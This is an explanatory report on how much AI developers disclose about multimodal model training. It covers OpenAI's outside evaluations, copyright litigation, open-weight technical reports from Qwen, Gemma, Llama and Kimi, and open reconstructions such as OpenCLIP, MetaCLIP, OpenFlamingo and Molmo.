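In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good, but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions and independent third parties should have a greater role.

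OpenAI has since given outside assessors early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors also receive non-public information where an assessment requires it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI showed outside reviewers how it had deliberately fine-tuned the models to estimate the worst misuse, and it changed the procedure after their comments. This safety experiment is the closest the account comes to describing an outside review of training methods. All the work described concerns capabilities, risks and safeguards, and none of it involves advising OpenAI on how much to publish about its architecture or data.

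Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. In one of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidentiality generally ends after two years, but a trade secret must be kept confidential for as long as it remains a trade secret.

METR (2026) worked under such an agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its text only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions because of that review. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". It also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not count on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Outsiders now see more than they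 did in 2023, but OpenAI still controls what they can disclose.

### Lawsuits

A developer that names its data sources tells copyright owners whom to sue and for what. Some observers suspected in 2023 that OpenAI withheld its sources partly for this reason. When Vincent asked Sutskever about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material.

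*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much money can be at stake. A group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies can train on books they have bought legally, but did not extend this to pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then settled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 20 July, puts the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before fees and costs. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have followed.

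Anthropic could have owed far more. The official notice to authors listed statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, and at the top of that range the same list of books would have cost about $72 billion. The settlement also leaves authors free to sue over a model's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so newer models still carry legal risk. The case was about books, but makers of image generators were already being sued by artists and the photo agency Getty Images in 2023.

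The same case shows why rights holders want the information. The settlement covered only books on an agreed list, drawn from the pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded. Once the list existed, rights holders filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the works on it by April 2026. The two sides had settled after extensive discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each must hand over evidence to the other. A photographer who only suspects that a model was trained on her pictures is in a much weaker position, because she needs some evidence to start a lawsuit before she can get more through discovery.

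Withholding details about training data also makes privacy harder to protect. People can't ask a company to remove their photographs from a dataset they have never heard of. By contrast, outside auditors found illegal images in LAION, a public collection of image links, because they could search it.

Legal exposure is a respectable reason for withholding training details when a developer acquired its data lawfully and fears years of expensive litigation while the law remains unsettled. It is a poor reason when the developer used pirated copies, since secrecy then protects the company from the people it wronged, but outsiders cannot tell which case they are looking at.

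Companies can also present data sources as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. That describes a developer's rules for filtering web pages and the exact share of each source, but hardly the use of Common Crawl, which OpenAI itself has disclosed. A company that relies on trade secrecy should therefore have to justify withholding each item separately. It could, for example, name its sources without giving the proportions, or show the proportions to an auditor in confidence. European law tries to strike a similar balance between disclosure and secrecy.

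### Staff time and copying

Documenting an enormous training set takes work. Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, says in IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* that even OpenAI doesn't always know what is in its training data, because there is too much to audit manually. That is a good reason for not describing every file, but a weaker reason for not listing sources, since the developer had to collect the data from somewhere. The public institutions behind Apertus 1.5 listed all of their sources.

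*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 possible disclosures. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index and engaged more with its researchers scored considerably higher, so effort matters. But IBM scored 95 while the average was about 40, and a lack of money can hardly explain why OpenAI and Google scored near the average. The scores cover companies and their flagship models, and don't separate out multimodal training.

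Developers also complain that rivals copy their models by distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation means training a model on a large number of another model's answers, which a rival can collect through the ordinary service without knowing how the developer trained the original. The threat is a reason to police accounts and to hide a model's full written reasoning, but it is little reason to withhold the names of datasets. If the accusations are right, open-weight models caught up partly by copying answers, so how far they lag behind closed models is weaker evidence about secrecy.

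### What each reason can justify

The table applies these arguments to the ten-item checklist.

| Reason | Good case for withholding | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Data mixture (5), stages and settings (6), ablations (8), weights, code and data (10) | Parameter count (1), how images and sound enter (2), data per modality (3), named sources (4), compute (7) |
| Safety | Compute-saving methods in items 6 and 8; weights and code (10) | Parameter count (1), compute (7), most named sources (4) |
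| Lawsuits | Named sources (4), release of the data (10) | Data per modality (3), data mixture (5) |
| Staff time | New experiments or searches for items 8 and 9 | Figures the developer already has, such as items 1 and 7 |
| Distillation | Weights (10) | Everything else |

None of the reasons does much to justify withholding item 9, the evaluation setup and train–test overlap. Some secrecy is sensible, because published questions can leak into training data and a test on weapons may contain dangerous material. But a developer can still describe its method and state how much of each test was in the training data. Searching for overlap takes some work, but OpenAI did it for GPT-4 and also disclosed that it had deliberately trained the model on part of the practice set for a well-known mathematics test. Two years later, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed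 its overlap.

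## What open-weight developers publish

Open-weight developers usually release a model with a technical report that outlines how they built it. Alibaba, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI have released multimodal models this way while keeping most of their training data private. Outsiders can run such a model on their own machines, examine its parts and train it further, and the developer can't change or withdraw their copies.

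### The developers' case

The Qwen team ends the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* by saying that it released the whole family of models to "catalyze community-driven innovation" in multimodal agents. The models' Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. Google uses the same licence for Gemma 4 and hopes that developers and researchers will customise and extend the models. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google's Gemma team argues that openness can spread the benefits of AI across society, but that developers must keep weighing it against malicious use. Both teams give reasons for sharing a finished model, but neither explains why it keeps the data private.

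A Portuguese project shows what people can do with the weights alone. *AMALIA-VL* (Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues, 2026) describes building an image-and-text model for European Portuguese, a language with more than 10 million speakers and very little multimodal training material. The team had Gemma 3 caption 250,000 public-domain images at three lengths, in Portuguese and English. For another dataset, they used Gemma 4 models to generate 4.8 million questions and answers about images, removed those in Brazilian Portuguese, and had Gemma 4 models answer each remaining question again. They kept the 1.9 million pairs on which the two answers agreed, then dropped the easy ones.

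Glória-Silva and colleagues nonetheless group Qwen, Gemma and the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai as families whose developers release the weights but keep training data and "key details" private. This also affects their own model, because if Gemma 4 tends to misdescribe some kind of picture, the error can pass into the Portuguese data, and nobody outside Google can trace its origin.

### How Qwen3-VL takes in images and video

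The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives far more information about images than any of the closed developers' cards. The encoder accepts images of different sizes and shapes. The architecture chapter doesn't give the patch size, but the configuration file released with the weights gives it as 16 pixels. The connector merges four patches into each token, so a token covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes up 1,024 tokens.

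The language model also needs to know where each token belongs in the picture and, for video, at what moment. Qwen models supply this information by rotating pairs of numbers inside each token's vector. The angle for pair *i* is

$$\theta_i = p\,\omega_i$$

where p is the token's position and ω is the speed of rotation for that pair. Fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, and slow pairs help with positions that are far apart. A video token has three positions, for time, height and width. In Qwen2.5-VL, each of the three had its own block of pairs, and so only part of the range of speeds. The Qwen team found that this made long videos harder to understand. In Qwen3-VL, it dealt the pairs out in turn, so that time, height and width each get fast and slow ones.

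The team also changed how the model represents time in videos. Qwen2.5-VL based position numbers on elapsed time, so the numbers became very large and widely spaced in long videos. Training the model to use them also required videos sampled at many different frame rates, which made the training data expensive to prepare. Qwen3-VL instead receives the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, although this uses a few more tokens.

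Explanations like these are useful to other developers because they include what went wrong with the earlier design. Another team could try either change on its own model without Alibaba's data.

### How the Qwen team trained it

The four pre-training steps listed in the first section add up to about 2.2 trillion tokens. The team trained the connector in the first step, then added interleaved documents, questions about images, science problems and a little video in the second. In the third step, it used much more video, along with examples of agents following instructions. The last step concentrated on long videos and long documents.

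Developers who mix such different material must decide how much each example counts. Counting every example equally gives a long document no more influence than a one-line caption, while counting every token equally gives long documents far more influence than captions. The Qwen team compromised by weighting each example by the square root of its length, so a 400-token example counts twice as much as a 100-token one.

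For reinforcement learning, the team selected about 30,000 problems whose answers a program or a fixed rule could check. It had an early version of the largest model answer each multimodal problem sixteen times and discarded the problems that model never got right. Then, for each model it was training, the team removed the problems that model already got right more than 90 per cent of the time. Another lab could apply the same filter to its own problems.

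Most of the computation took place before any of this, however. Qwen3-VL starts from Qwen3 language models, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text and describes in a separate report. The largest version uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives these totals for the vision training (leaving out the connector step) and the earlier language training:

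$$C_{\text{vision}} \approx 6 \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{23}$$

$$C_{\text{language}} \approx 6 \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24}$$

Qwen3-VL gained most of its knowledge from language training, which took about seventeen times as much computation as its multimodal training. The Qwen3 report describes the language training but doesn't publish the text data either.

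### Where the Qwen account stops

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives many figures for specialised data. The team used 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, spread evenly over ten types of document, and 4 million internal documents. It also collected more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises and made 6 million captions for scientific diagrams. The report names several public datasets that the team used to teach the model to locate objects, including COCO, Objects365 and RefCOCO.

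The paper gives no size for the general collections of captioned web images and interleaved documents, which are probably among the largest. It also omits the shares of the pre-training mixture, so readers can't tell whether the exercises made up 1 per cent of the training or 20 per cent. For reinforcement learning, the team says it fixed the ratio of tasks after "extensive preliminary experiments", but doesn't give the ratio. The paper mentions up to 10,000 GPUs but not how long they ran.

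Even a partial list of training sources helps a reader interpret the scores. RefCOCO, for example, is both a training source and one of the benchmarks. This is legitimate because its training and test portions are separate, but a high score on it is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

The Qwen3-VL team is unusually open about how it tested video. It allowed its own model up to 2,048 frames per video and about 224,000 video tokens in total, which is enough for 350 frames at the usual maximum of 640 tokens each, or all 2,048 frames at about 109 tokens each. Because of limits on the services it used, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only 512 frames, GPT-5 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 100, and it warns that the comparison may not be fair. A reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake the effect of having fewer frames for a weakness in those three models.

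### Four families against the checklist

Other open-weight developers differ in what they publish and what they withhold. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) is largely about training text and vision together, from pre-training through to reinforcement learning. Shanghai AI Laboratory's August 2025 report on InternVL3.5 covers a family of vision models that combine the laboratory's own image encoders with language models from other developers, mostly Qwen3.

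All four families in the table accept images and video. Three of the five Gemma 4 sizes also accept audio. "Not found" has the same meaning as in the table of closed models.

| Item | Qwen3-VL | Kimi K2.5 | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameter count | Six sizes, 2 to 235 billion | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | Several sizes, 1 to 241 billion | Five sizes, 2.3 to 31 billion |
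| 2. How images, audio and video enter | Explained in detail | Explained in detail | Explained in detail | Explained in detail |
| 3. Data per modality | Tokens per step, not split | About 15 trillion mixed tokens, not split | About 250 billion tokens; rough split between text and multimodal | Not found |
| 4. Named data sources | Some public datasets; much in-house | Mostly categories | Some public datasets; earlier InternVL data | Categories only |
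| 5. Data mixture | Not found for pre-training | Constant ratio of images to text; value not found | Text to multimodal, 1 to 2.5 | Not found |
| 6. Stages and settings | Stages and sequence lengths; few other settings | Stages and sequence lengths | Stages and sequence lengths | Brief outline, "similar" to Gemma 3 |
| 7. Training compute | Up to 10,000 GPUs; no total | No total | No total | Type and number of chips; no duration |
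| 8. Ablations | Some | Some | Some | None on training |
| 9. Evaluation setup and overlap | Detailed setup; no overlap figures | Setup; no overlap figures | Setup; no overlap figures | Some setup; filtering mentioned, no overlap figures |
| 10. Weights, code and data | Weights | Weights | Weights, code and some data | Weights |

All of these developers explain the second item, which the three closed cards in the earlier table leave out. Part of the reason must be practical, since nobody can run a downloaded model without knowing how to feed it a picture. Users don't need the data mixture to run the model, and only InternVL3.5 comes close to giving its mixture. Its developers also released some data. Glória-Silva and colleagues used 100,000 examples from an InternVL3.5 collection of preferred and rejected answers to train their Portuguese model.

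### Gemma loses its token count

Google published the number of training tokens for each of the first three generations of Gemma. The largest Gemma 1 model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, the largest Gemma 2 on 13 trillion and the largest Gemma 3 on 14 trillion. The Gemma 3 report also gives separate figures for the smaller models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no token count for any of its five model sizes and does not explain the omission.

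Google does not publish the number of tokens it used to train the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so readers cannot work out the training compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they could multiply 6 by 27 billion parameters by 14 trillion tokens and get about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Readers cannot calculate Gemma 4's compute from the hardware either. Google trained the model on 10,240 of its v6e chips, but does not give the training time or the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved.

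A single sentence describes the data, listing web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 adds a few details, such as that the text covers more than 140 languages, but gives no amounts. Readers might guess that Google used about as much data as it did for Gemma 3, since the team describes the pre-training as similar, but they can't check.

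In other respects Google has become more open. Gemma 3 came with Google's own terms of use, which restricted certain uses, whereas Apache 2.0 has no such restrictions. The new report also has useful results on image detail. Users can choose how many tokens each picture takes, from 70 to 1,120, and Google tested the models at two of the settings. These are the scores on a benchmark of questions about infographics:

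| Gemma 4 model | Image encoder | 1,120 tokens | 280 tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 550 million parameters | 92.0 | 82.8 | 9.2 |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million parameters | 89.3 | 77.8 | 11.5 |
| 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| E4B | 150 million parameters | 70.0 | 54.8 | 15.2 |
| E2B | 150 million parameters | 63.9 | 44.6 | 19.3 |

The 12-billion-parameter model, which has no encoder, loses far more than the others, including the two smaller ones. The higher setting is the better choice when using it to read dense documents. The difference may come from the missing encoder or from something else in the training, and Google doesn't report an experiment that would show which.

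### Llama loses its report

Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 is one of the most detailed that any large company has published. It gives the largest model's size (405 billion parameters), the number of text tokens (15.6 trillion) and the training compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations). It also gives the approximate text mixture, which was half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent other languages.

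The same report describes experiments with images, video and speech. Meta's researchers trained an image encoder on 2.5 billion captioned pictures, then connected it to the finished language model through new layers. They trained these layers on about 6 billion more image–text pairs and left the language model unchanged. For speech, they trained an encoder on about 15 million hours of recordings. Meta was not yet releasing these multimodal versions when it published the report.

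Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without publishing most of the method used to build it. Llama 4 was the first generation of Llama to learn from text and images together from the start of pre-training. Meta published a blog post and a model card, but no report comparable to the one for Llama 3. The post mentions the type of image encoder and several training techniques, in a paragraph or less each. It doesn't give the data mixture or describe any experiments that another team could repeat.

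The card still gives some basic figures. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. These figures put its estimated training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta also discloses that the data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Meta no longer publishes a technical report, but it still gives the token count, which Google has dropped from its technical report for Gemma.

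### What the weights reveal

Anyone with a model's files can count its parameters and see how its layers fit together, even if the developer has never described them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which handles text, images and video, is an example. Moonshot made it available as a service on 16 July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the number of active parameters, the training datasets and the training methods among the details still undisclosed. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and to give details of the architecture, training and evaluations in a technical report.

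Moonshot released K3's weights and configuration on 26 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study by outside researchers, reports from these that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, because it sends each token to only 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that needs less compute and a fixed amount of memory, and 24 can use the whole input. The researchers found that Moonshot had kept almost the same proportion of the two layer types as in an earlier model one fifty-eighth the size. They could not make this comparison for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed three days after K3, because its developer had not disclosed the layout.

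Published weights also let outsiders run any tests they like. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle several kinds of input and output, tested four closed models through their developers' services. The researchers ran Llama 4 Maverick on their own hardware, using a compressed version of the weights.

Outsiders can check developers' claims by testing the downloadable version of a model. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta had earned that ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site's operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

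Outside tests can mislead as well. Glória-Silva and colleagues compared their Portuguese model with several open-weight ones. On a test of finding objects from a description, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.2 out of 100, while GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 86.9. Yet the Qwen team reports about 89 for the same model on tests from the same RefCOCO collection. The most likely explanation is a difference in format. Qwen3-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a scoring program that expects a different scale would mark nearly every answer wrong. Testers who have the weights can settle such a question, but they still need the developer's instructions.

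Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the sampling settings for the vision tests and gives scores with and without Python code, which the model can use to work on an image. Few outsiders could repeat the tests on their own machines, though, because the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter.

Some developers also release the version of a model that precedes instruction tuning. Google DeepMind offers both versions of Gemma 4, so researchers can give each the same picture and see what the later training changed. If only the final version is available, they cannot easily tell whether a behavior, such as refusing to identify a person in a photograph, comes from pre-training or a later stage.

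### What the weights can't show

An open-weight release can leave training compute unknown because the size of the weights file doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would be the same size if Google had trained it on twice as much data. From Kimi K3's active parameter count, a reader can calculate that training took about 6.2 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, but the files don't record the number of training tokens.

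Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same total and active parameter counts as K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", mostly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas. Someone with both sets of weights could measure how much each parameter changed, but couldn't work out from this how much computation Moonshot used or which tasks caused the changes.

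Training data is almost as well hidden. Testers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage or caption word for word, which is good evidence that it was in the training data. A failed attempt proves very little, because models learn from far more material than they can reproduce. Testers also can't work out the mixture of training data from what a model is good at. Strong results on charts could come from many charts, a small number of excellent ones, or reinforcement learning on chart questions.

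Data that a developer removed leaves even less trace. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Outsiders can test how well the model hacks and compare it with K3, but they would have to ask Moonshot what data it removed and whether that included material useful for defending computers.

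The weights show only the design the developer chose. Researchers who download Gemma 4 can see that the 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder and the 31-billion-parameter model has one. They can't see whether Google tried the larger model without an encoder and got worse results, or never tried it. A team deciding whether to build its next model without an encoder would have to run the experiment itself.

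## Fully open releases and attempts to rebuild undisclosed models

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can examine the finished model, but they can't repeat the work that produced it. Some researchers conclude that a model counts as scientific evidence only if other people can rebuild it and study its training data. These researchers release all of their own materials. Several groups have also tried to reconstruct well-known models whose developers kept the data private.

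### The case for releasing everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, takes this position with its Molmo models. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) complain that scientists lack "foundational knowledge" about how to build a strong image-and-text model from scratch. The developers of the best models don't share this knowledge, and many open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models instead.

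In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) point out that academics can't study how web-scraped data affects a model's performance and safety if the developer keeps that data private. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that reports on open-weight models often omit detailed ablations, which makes it hard to work out where the scores come from.

The argument applies more to explanations than to scores, because anyone with the weights can check a score. The history of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, shows how easily people can mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the method.

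### CLIP and its missing pairs

OpenAI published CLIP in early 2021, and its vision encoder later became a standard part of image-and-text models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe the training method in enough detail to copy. At each step the model receives 32,768 pictures and their captions, and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. The loss for picture *i* is

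$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here s is the similarity between a picture's vector and a caption's vector, and τ is a number, adjusted during training, that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the picture is far more similar to its own caption than to the other 32,767 captions. CLIP also learns from the same calculation run from captions to pictures.

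OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights, but not the 400 million image–text pairs used to train it. The paper describes them in a few sentences. Radford and colleagues drew up a list of 500,000 queries, looked for pairs whose text contained one of them, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It also included pairs of words that tend to occur together and the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, but the paper gives no cut-off for either. The paper describes the source of the images only as "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet".

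### OpenCLIP and a substitute dataset

OpenAI has never released the image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use public collections instead, most commonly LAION. A volunteer community built LAION from image addresses and captions in Common Crawl. The volunteers used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each image matched its caption, and dropped the pairs with low scores. The English part of the largest LAION collection has 2.32 billion pairs.

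Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained encoders on LAION with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the training program. They used the same encoder designs as OpenAI and largely the same settings, on up to 1,520 GPUs. The main difference was a larger batch, and their control experiments suggested that this changed the scores by half a point at most. These are the results for the largest design that both groups trained:

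| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet (naming the object in a photo) | Average of 35 varied datasets | COCO (finding the photo for a caption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 75.5 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.32 billion | 75.2 | 54.6 | 71.1 |

OpenCLIP nearly matched the original on ImageNet, using almost six times as many pairs, and beat it by ten points at finding photos. The two families also improved at different rates as they grew. Cherti and colleagues fitted a curve to each:

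$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

E is the error rate, C is the training compute, and α, which is negative, sets how fast errors fall as compute grows. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP, so ten times the compute would cut errors by about 31 per cent and 22 per cent. OpenCLIP improved faster on COCO, where the same increase would cut errors by about 17 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for OpenAI's models.

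Since the designs were the same, Cherti and colleagues suspect the data caused the difference. OpenAI's queries may have favoured ImageNet, which takes its categories from WordNet. LAION's filter favoured pictures that closely match their captions, which is what a photo-finding test measures. The researchers couldn't train on OpenAI's pairs to confirm this. Even so, OpenAI's rate of improvement is not a property of contrastive training in general.

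*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) observes that LAION imitates OpenAI's dataset but relies on an OpenAI model, CLIP, as its filter. If CLIP failed to recognise something in a picture, the filter was likely to remove the picture and its caption, leaving fewer examples of it for training new models. The volunteers could filter the collection this way only because OpenAI had released CLIP's weights.

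### MetaCLIP and the selection method

In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) from Meta and New York University tried to recover OpenAI's selection method without using CLIP as a filter. They began by rebuilding the list of 500,000 queries, taking 86,654 from WordNet and 251,465 from single words in Wikipedia. They had to guess the cut-off for word pairs, and chose one that gave about 100,000. The remaining 61,235 were Wikipedia titles. The team couldn't find the search figures that OpenAI had used, so they ranked the titles by page views on 26 randomly chosen days.

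Next they searched captions from Common Crawl for these queries. About half of the English pairs contained at least one, which left 1.6 billion pairs. About 16,000 queries accounted for 94.5 per cent of the matches, and 114,000 had none. The word "photo" alone matched 54 million times.

The last step was to even this out with OpenAI's limit of 20,000. In the team's version, a query with n matches selects each of its pairs with probability 20,000/n, or with certainty if it has fewer than 20,000. A pair stays if any of its queries selects it:

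$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{q}\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{20{,}000}{n_q}\right)\right)$$

A caption that matches only "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of staying in the dataset. If it also names a rare bird that a few hundred captions mention, it is certain to stay. About 400 million image-caption pairs remained.

The team then trained the same small encoder on several datasets, for the same number of steps, and tested each on ImageNet:

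| Training data | ImageNet score |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all languages | 54.1 |
| Common Crawl, English only | 57.4 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 60.0 |
| MetaCLIP before balancing | 60.8 |
| OpenAI's pairs (CLIP) | 63.4 |
| MetaCLIP after balancing | 65.5 |

Balancing alone added 4.7 points, and scores for the best and worst datasets differed by more than 11 points with no change to the model. With a larger encoder, MetaCLIP scored 76.2 and CLIP 75.5.

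Xu, Xie and colleagues' models scored higher than CLIP, but the team did not recover CLIP's data. They took their image-text pairs from web crawls between January 2021 and January 2023, so most of the crawls they used came after CLIP's publication. Two and a half years after CLIP, they had a method that works at least as well as OpenAI's, though it uses two guessed cut-offs and a different data source. They published the selection code, which other teams can run on their own web data.

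### Flamingo and OpenFlamingo

Flamingo, which DeepMind described in April 2022, could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, such as pictures with their captions. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, joined a finished vision encoder to a finished language model and left both unchanged during the main training. One new component reduces each image or video, whatever its size, to 64 tokens. The team also inserted new layers into the language model to bring in information from those tokens:

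$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\, f(h, v)$$

Here h is the vector that the language model is processing, v stands for the visual tokens, and f is the new layer. Since α starts at zero, tanh(α) does too, so the combined model at first behaves exactly like the original language model. The pictures gain influence gradually as training changes α.

The paper also reports that the training data consisted of 1.8 billion captioned images from an earlier Google collection, another 312 million with longer captions, 27 million short videos, and text and pictures from 43 million web pages. Training the largest model took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's chips. In the conference checklist at the end, the team answered "yes" to specifying all the training details and "no" to including code and data, explaining, "The code and the data are proprietary." DeepMind also kept the weights private.

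Gao and colleagues copied the architecture and found public replacements for the other parts:

| Part | Flamingo | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | DeepMind's own | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Language model | DeepMind's Chinchilla | Public models such as MPT |
| Captioned images | 2.1 billion, private | 2 billion, from LAION |
| Web pages with pictures | 43 million, private | 101 million, from Multimodal C4 |
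| Videos | 27 million, private | None |

The OpenFlamingo team trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 64 GPUs and didn't attempt the 80-billion-parameter version of Flamingo. Averaged over seven datasets, the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo reached 85 per cent of the original Flamingo's performance and the 9-billion-parameter one reached 89 per cent.

These averages don't show that OpenFlamingo gains less than Flamingo from worked examples, the ability Flamingo was known for. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the larger OpenFlamingo scored 52.7 without examples, slightly ahead of the original's 51.8. With 32 examples, Flamingo scored 60.4 and OpenFlamingo 53.3. Gao and colleagues suspect the smaller gain comes from their training web pages, most of which had few pictures and so gave the model little practice at connecting several images. DeepMind's collection also kept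 pictures where they had appeared on the page, whereas Multimodal C4 uses CLIP to pair them with sentences.

The team's 4-billion-parameter models did worse than its 3-billion-parameter ones on most datasets because trouble with the software that splits training across GPUs led the team to freeze the vectors for two special markers in the larger models. In a small test, freezing these vectors cut the VQAv2 score from 17.6 to 5.5. The encoder, the language model and the data all differed from DeepMind's, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the remaining gap with DeepMind's model.

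### Captions borrowed from closed models

By 2024, open models were often trained on captions written by closed models, because detailed captions are expensive to collect. ShareGPT4V, for example, is a public dataset with captions by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4V was trained on, so a model trained on these captions depends indirectly on undisclosed data. Deitke and colleagues describe such models as effectively distillations of closed ones. Another team can repeat the method only if a better model already exists to write the captions.

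For Molmo, Ai2 asked people to describe each picture aloud for 60 seconds, later 90, and gave them seven questions to cover. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into clean captions. Asking people to type had produced poor results, because typing long paragraphs is slow and people tend to mention only a few obvious things. They could also paste in an answer from a chatbot, while a recording served as proof that no image model had written the description.

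The resulting dataset has 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a standard caption collection. At a minute each, the 1.3 million recordings come to more than 20,000 hours of speech. The team also gathered 2.3 million examples of people pointing at things in pictures, which taught Molmo to count objects by pointing to each in turn. For questions about charts and documents, the team had a language model write code to draw them, then write questions from the code rather than the image.

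The largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, had the highest average on 11 academic benchmarks according to the paper's introduction, but came second to GPT-4o according to its abstract. In a test of human preference, it came just behind GPT-4o and ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That test used 325,231 human comparisons, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

The 72-billion-parameter version of Molmo starts from Alibaba's Qwen2 language model and OpenAI's CLIP encoder, both trained on private data, so the same survey is too generous in describing Molmo as "built entirely from scratch". Deitke and colleagues planned another version with Ai2's OLMo language model and the MetaCLIP encoder, to make all the training data public. They found that MetaCLIP, a reconstruction of CLIP, worked about as well as CLIP in Molmo and can therefore replace it there.

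Molmo 2, which Ai2 described in a January 2026 paper, adds video and again uses data collected without closed image models. Ai2 reports that Molmo 2 scored 38.4 at pointing to things in videos, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, from September 2025, came with 85 million captioned images for pre-training, 22 million instruction examples and the training code. Its developers designed the training to fit a budget of $16,000.

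### FineVision and the public datasets

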